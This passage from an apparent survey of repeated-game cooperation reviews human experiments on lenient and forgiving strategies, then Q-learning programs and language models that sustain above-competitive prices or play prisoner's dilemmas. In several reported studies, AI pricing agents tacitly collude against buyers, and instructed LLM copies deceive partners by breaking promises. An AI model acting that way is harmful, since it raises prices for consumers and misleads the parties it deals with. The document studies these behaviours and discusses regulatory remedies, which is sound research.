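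Waiting before punishing also gives a player better evidence about the other's intentions. A single defection is seven times as likely from someone who means to defect as from someone who means to cooperate, and two in a row are 49 times as likely. The lenient grim strategies, which account for 46 percent of play at a ratio of 2, resemble a low trigger price in Green and Porter's model because their punishments are rare but long.

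Other lenient strategies can be exploited. Tit for two tats is not an equilibrium in any treatment, because a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers its punishment except through errors. Almost nobody tried this. Leniency can survive if exploiting it gains little, and against the actual population, the best exploitative strategy that Fudenberg and colleagues considered would have earned about 5 percent more than the best cooperative one at a ratio of 2, and only 0.2 percent more at a ratio of 4.

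Kindness seems to matter less. After the games, subjects divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient than those who gave less.

### When players can explain themselves

Arechar and colleagues also let some of their 312 participants send a free message with each move, stating which move they had intended. The messages could be false. At a ratio of 2, intended cooperation rose from 33 to 44 percent of moves. At a ratio of 1.5, messages did not help, and first-round cooperation fell from 39 to 28 percent, though this drop was only marginally significant.

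Most messages were honest, but when a player defected and claimed to have meant to cooperate, the claim was true only 24 percent of the time at the higher ratio and 8 percent at the lower one. At the higher ratio, partners cooperated after 52 percent of these excuses if the player had cooperated in the round before, but after only 16 percent if the player had just used the same excuse. When the player had cooperated and then admitted to defecting, partners cooperated 29 percent of the time.

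An excuse therefore earns leniency about once. At the higher ratio, players who usually opened with cooperation and a true message earned 0.95 points a round, against 0.85 for the others. At the lower ratio, players who usually opened by defecting and claiming otherwise earned 0.43, against 0.24 for the others. Arechar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which players could see each other's true intentions. Most responded only to those intentions and ignored the actual moves, and cooperation rose wherever it could be an equilibrium.

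### Public and private signals

People cooperate about as well when each player has only a private impression of the other's moves as they do with perfect information, although in theory private impressions make cooperation much harder. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three treatments with the same expected payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9. In the first, players saw their partner's true move. In the other two, each player received a signal of what the partner did, which was wrong 10 percent of the time. Players saw both signals in one of these treatments and only their own in the other.

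| | True moves | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperates after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperates after defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

With public signals, one round of mutual defection would have been enough to deter defection, but win-stay lose-shift again had a negligible share. With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy, with a 20 percent share, keeps a running score of good and bad signals and defects when the score falls below zero. A player using it can keep cooperating after an isolated misperception without knowing what the partner saw.

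Players responded less to noisy signals than to true moves, whereas the simplest belief-free equilibrium requires them to respond more. In that equilibrium, the probability of cooperating should be 0.29 higher after a good signal than after a bad one when players see true moves, and about 0.37 higher when signals are noisy. The actual differences were 0.35 with true moves, 0.25 with public signals and 0.30 with private ones. In their published article, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) also conclude that strategies are more complex and more lenient when monitoring is imperfect.

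Noise can also make people harsher. In Evans and Sesmero's *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), each player's payoff included an independent random shock, and players had to infer their partner's move from the result. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 48, being exploited pays 13, and shocks range up to 24 in either direction, so a cooperator who receives 30 cannot tell whether the partner cooperated or defected. Players cooperated less than they did without shocks, and they shifted from tit-for-tat towards always-defect and grim trigger. Evans and Sesmero suggest that players feared missing a defection and also hoped to hide their own. The Harvard subjects always saw the actual move and knew the error rate, which may be why noise made them more lenient.

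Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study correlated signals in a laboratory experiment where the degree of correlation depends on both players' moves.

### What a short record of moves can show

Estimates from subjects' moves of how many use each strategy depend on which candidate strategies the researchers list. If the list omits a strategy, its users are counted under the most similar strategy on the list, so some of the Harvard subjects classed as lenient may have been apologetic. For games in which subjects could send messages, Arechar and colleagues narrowed 1,713 candidate strategies to five, which still failed to predict 26 to 30 percent of choices.

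The subjects may also randomise. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both cooperative types play "semi-grim" strategies. Their probability of cooperating is high after mutual cooperation, low after mutual defection, and in between after either player has exploited the other. If this is right, punishment has no fixed length, and what looks like leniency or forgiveness is partly chance.

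Fudenberg and colleagues' method classifies a generous tit-for-tat player as using tit for three tats, so they tested whether random forgiveness could explain the leniency they saw. After adding randomising strategies, they still attributed most of the leniency to longer memory. Players' choices also depended on what the partner had done two rounds earlier, which a rule with a one-round memory cannot explain. Memory may matter even more in long games, where Romero and Rosokha (2017) found that cooperation declined over the course of a game because of features of strategies that look back further than one round. They also found that the usual estimation method can overlook these features.

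## Do learning algorithms and language models punish briefly and then forgive?

Researchers can read a simple learning program's strategy directly, whereas they have to infer a person's from a short record of moves. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates, for each situation and possible move, the discounted payoff from making that move and playing well afterwards. After each move, the program adjusts its estimate for that situation and move towards the payoff it received plus δ times the highest estimate in the new situation. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. When learning ends, the table gives a response to every history the program can remember, so researchers can calculate whether each response is a best reply.

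### Price wars that end

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of these programs set prices for two competing products. Each program had 15 prices to choose from and remembered only the two prices of the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude. A session usually ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, the programs by then earned on average 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make over the one-round equilibrium.

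To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in response, the first program also kept its price low, and both prices then gradually recovered. In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

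None of the programs learned grim trigger. Random trials during learning act like trembles, so a program that punished forever would soon be stuck in a price war. The learned punishment is closer to Abreu's stick-and-carrot, but milder, and it ends gradually.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated each program's best reply to the other's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs played a best reply at their usual prices. Across all 225 situations, the programs were "very rarely" in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, although their average loss was below 2 percent. The experiment therefore shows recovery and near-optimal play in normal conditions, but not optimal play after every history.

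### A cheater who keeps cheating

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same price war and recovery. They then calculated the most profitable deviation of any length against each program's final strategy.

| | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
|---|---|---|
| Time to return to the old prices | usually 5 to 7 periods | 4.7 periods on average |
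| Pairs in which a one-period price cut loses money | over 95% | 92% |
| Pairs in which both programs play a best reply at their usual prices | about half | 1 of 1,024 |
| Average gain from switching to the best reply | 0.2% | 17.5% |

Forcing a program to cut its price for one period cannot show whether a longer deviation would pay, because the program that made the cut returns to its own strategy in the next period. If no single-period departure from the usual prices pays but a longer one does, the one-shot deviation principle implies that the strategy prescribes a poor move at some point after the first departure. Punishment does not make the longer deviation unprofitable, and the programs keep their prices high because they never try it.

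The results in the bottom two rows are hard to reconcile. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the earlier figures, and the gap may come partly from differences in training. Their programs learned for a fixed two million steps, with a restart every 10,000, whereas the earlier programs learned until their strategies were stable.

Another objection is that price rises set off price wars too, as Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in 960 of their pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, prices return to the same point from every possible starting situation. These findings are weaker evidence against deterrence than the profitable deviations are, because win-stay lose-shift and the longer all-or-none strategies also punish any mismatch and recover from every situation, yet are subgame perfect when the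 payoffs and δ are right.

The programs' cooperation also depends on the partner they trained with, because each pair settles on its own convention. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, their extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent of a monopoly's extra profit. With learning still on, it rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that with learning off, the price index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

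### When learning reaches a forgiving equilibrium

For the prisoner's dilemma, researchers can prove more. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a Q-learning program that remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself, with both players using the same table. If the program starts out always defecting, it can learn win-stay lose-shift in three steps:

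1. Both players defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value, P/(1 − δ). If the initial estimate for cooperating there is higher, the program eventually starts to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. It still defects after mutual cooperation, so the two players alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls.
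3. When that estimate drops below the one for cooperating, the program cooperates after mutual cooperation as well, which completes win-stay lose-shift.

The initial estimates therefore have to be optimistic, within limits. In a donation game with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and δ = 0.9, the initial estimate for cooperating must lie between 0 and about 9.5 after mutual defection, and between about 9.5 and 20 after mutual cooperation. In the simulations, the program did not reach win-stay lose-shift if any of these conditions failed.

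The proof also requires one round of punishment to satisfy the length condition. The running example cannot meet this condition, but the donation game above does when δ is above 1/2. Random trials must also be rare, because they weaken the incentives just as trembles do. At δ = 0.9, win-stay lose-shift in this donation game remains a best reply to itself only if the program tries the other move less than about 10 percent of the time. With random trials, the formal theorem guarantees only that the result will, with high probability, be either win-stay lose-shift or the alternating pattern of step 2.

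When these conditions hold, win-stay lose-shift is subgame perfect, so the program learns to recover from mistakes and plays a best reply after every history. The main limitation is that both players share a table, so they change strategy at the same moment. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners switch between strategies but play win-stay lose-shift most of the time. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simplified pricing market also learned win-stay lose-shift.

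The running example needs two rounds of punishment. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, Ueda (2021) lets two players take turns learning the best strategy against the other's current one, and looks for pairs of strategies that neither player would change. In the running example, two players who both use two-round all-or-none form such a pair when δ > 0.618, the threshold for two rounds of mutual punishment. Ueda's second condition, which involves P − S, results from a sign error, and the corrected inequality always holds.

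Ueda's test compares moves after every two-round history, including those the strategy would never produce, so it covers best replies as well as recovery. The pair also remains an equilibrium if the players learn with longer memories. TFT-ATFT fails the test, as its lack of subgame perfection suggests. The result shows that learners who reach two-round all-or-none will stay there, but not how often they reach it from other starting points.

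Designers can also build forgiveness into an agent, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in 2017 with agents that learn both a cooperative and a selfish way of playing. Each agent cooperates and keeps an estimate of how much its partner has gained by defecting. If the total gets too large, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the gain and then cooperates again, much as the length condition prescribes. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a coin-collecting game and a version of the video game Pong, against copies of itself and against partners that always cooperated or always defected. These tests do not show whether the agent's play is a best reply after every history.

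### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers can't read a large language model's strategy from a table, so they have to observe how it plays. Akata and colleagues (2025) paired the 2023 model GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, as a grim-trigger player would.

Retaliation is still common in newer models. *CoopEval* (2026), a social dilemma benchmark that tests models including GPT-5.2, reports defection rates of 80 to 100 percent against players who defected in the previous round. These rates don't show how long the retaliation lasts. *CoopEval* also reports that repeated play hardly changes with δ. A strategy chosen as a best reply should change when δ crosses a threshold, so this is a reason to doubt that the models weigh future losses as the theory assumes.

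*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured recovery directly. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, played 30 rounds without knowing how long the game would last, and the computer reversed each move with probability 0.1. Some copies were instructed to be benevolent or deceptive, while neutral copies simply tried to maximise their payoff.

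Without messages, a neutral copy returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09. In one game, the two players took turns retaliating and then both defected until the end. When the players could send free messages, the probability rose to 0.22, and the neutral copies' moves looked less like "two tits for a tat" and more like forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

Messages helped because they were mostly true. Neutral copies broke 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive copies broke 84 percent. Against a neutral partner with messages allowed, a deceptive copy earned 1.69 points a round and another neutral copy earned 2.33. This shows that one kind of exploitation scored worse than neutral play, but not that every deviation would.

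Retaliation is also hard to target in a four-player game where everyone shares a common resource, because nobody can withhold cooperation from the cheater alone. In that game, messages raised the payoff of a single deceptive player among three benevolent ones from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies whether models that apologise go on to cooperate, and how their opponents respond. Each scenario is a separate experiment, not a round in a continuing game, so it cannot show whether two models return to lasting cooperation.

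### A scripted betrayal and a scripted apology

The clearest example of a language model retaliating and then forgiving comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026). Two players, run by Google's Gemini Pro, chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25 points, but if both produce 3.75 units, each earns 28.1. The models reached this cooperative level within five rounds by making concessions in turn.

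In round 6, the experimenters set one model's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other model retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the experimenters cut the first model's output to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other model went back to 3.75. Because 2.5 is below the cooperative level of 3.75, the apology works like a penance that benefits the other model.

The test shows that the model can resume cooperation, but not that its retaliation would deter a defector. Defecting gains 3.5 points, but if the model retaliates with 5 units for one round, a defector who also produces 5 loses only 3.1. Two such rounds would deter a player with δ above about 0.67, but we don't know how long the model would have punished an offender who never apologised, because the experimenters scripted the apology.

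The model may also have been following instructions. The cooperative prompt Yao and colleagues published for a related bidding game tells the model to match low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round.

Cooperation in this game could not have been subgame perfect, because the models knew which round was the last, and backward induction from that round rules out cooperation throughout. The models partly followed this reasoning. One raised its output in round 9, and its partner played the one-round best reply in round 10.

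### Making a model more forgiving

Researchers can also try to change a model's willingness to forgive by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B as it gave forgiving and unforgiving responses. They then added multiples of the average difference between the two sets to the model's activations while it made decisions in eight short scenarios.

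A second model rated the answers as more forgiving in every game, but the choices often became less forgiving. When the model had to decide how much money to entrust to someone who had betrayed it, it talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious amount, around $30. Its choices also became less forgiving when it could pay to punish someone and when it had to choose a partner. The same method worked better for altruism, raising the average gift to a stranger from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100.

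In each scenario, the model made one decision after reading a described history, which in some cases came from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment therefore did not test whether cooperation would last or whether forgiving was a best reply. It does show that a model's forgiving language is poor evidence of forgiving behaviour.

### Language models that set prices

The same gap between words and actions appears in pricing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, and their written reasoning mentioned avoiding a price war. With a discount factor of 0, prices stayed at the competitive level. But a model may fear a price war even if its rival would never start one.

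Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers punish price cuts by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a period, and comparing the rival's later prices in the two versions. Q-learning programs punished the cut one period later by lowering their own price 1.3 times as much, and the seller that cut first lost money. Of nine language models that received only a prompt, one punished. Most of the language models that wrote about price wars never engaged in one.

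Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning, and what a model learned depended on its training partner:

- **A copy of itself:** it learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival.
- **A tit-for-tat rival:** it learned to keep prices high, but never to punish.
- **A rival that undercuts:** it learned to match price cuts, which is a form of tit-for-tat.

When paired with copies of themselves, the last two kinds of model could earn the same cartel profits, but only the price-matchers enforced them, and only in four of nine training runs. Even then, a cheater gained from price cuts of up to 5 percent and lost only on large ones. None of the models learned to fight the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, although doing so would have been profitable. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to fight them,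 but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those where they had been forced to.

### Who pays when cooperation recovers

When the players are competing sellers, a strategy that returns to cooperation can be efficient for them but harm their buyers, who pay higher prices. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, the average price was 1.78 before the forced cut, about 20 percent above the competitive price of 1.47. After the cut, the rival's price fell to roughly the competitive level, but the sellers resumed cooperating less than five periods later.

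The concern also applies to real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted pricing software, but only when several competitors in a market used it.

The right response to high prices depends on what causes them. If retaliation sustains them, penalties can make collusion less attractive. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a model by Harrington in which fixed fines do not change the long-run cartel price, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. If prices are high because the programs follow a fixed markup or misjudge the market, there is no threat of retaliation to remove, and Tran and Yu argue that such cases need a different remedy. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could test firms' pricing programs in simulated markets, which they cannot do with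 human managers. A test that forces only a one-period price cut would miss the longer deviations that made cheating profitable in almost every pair that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined.
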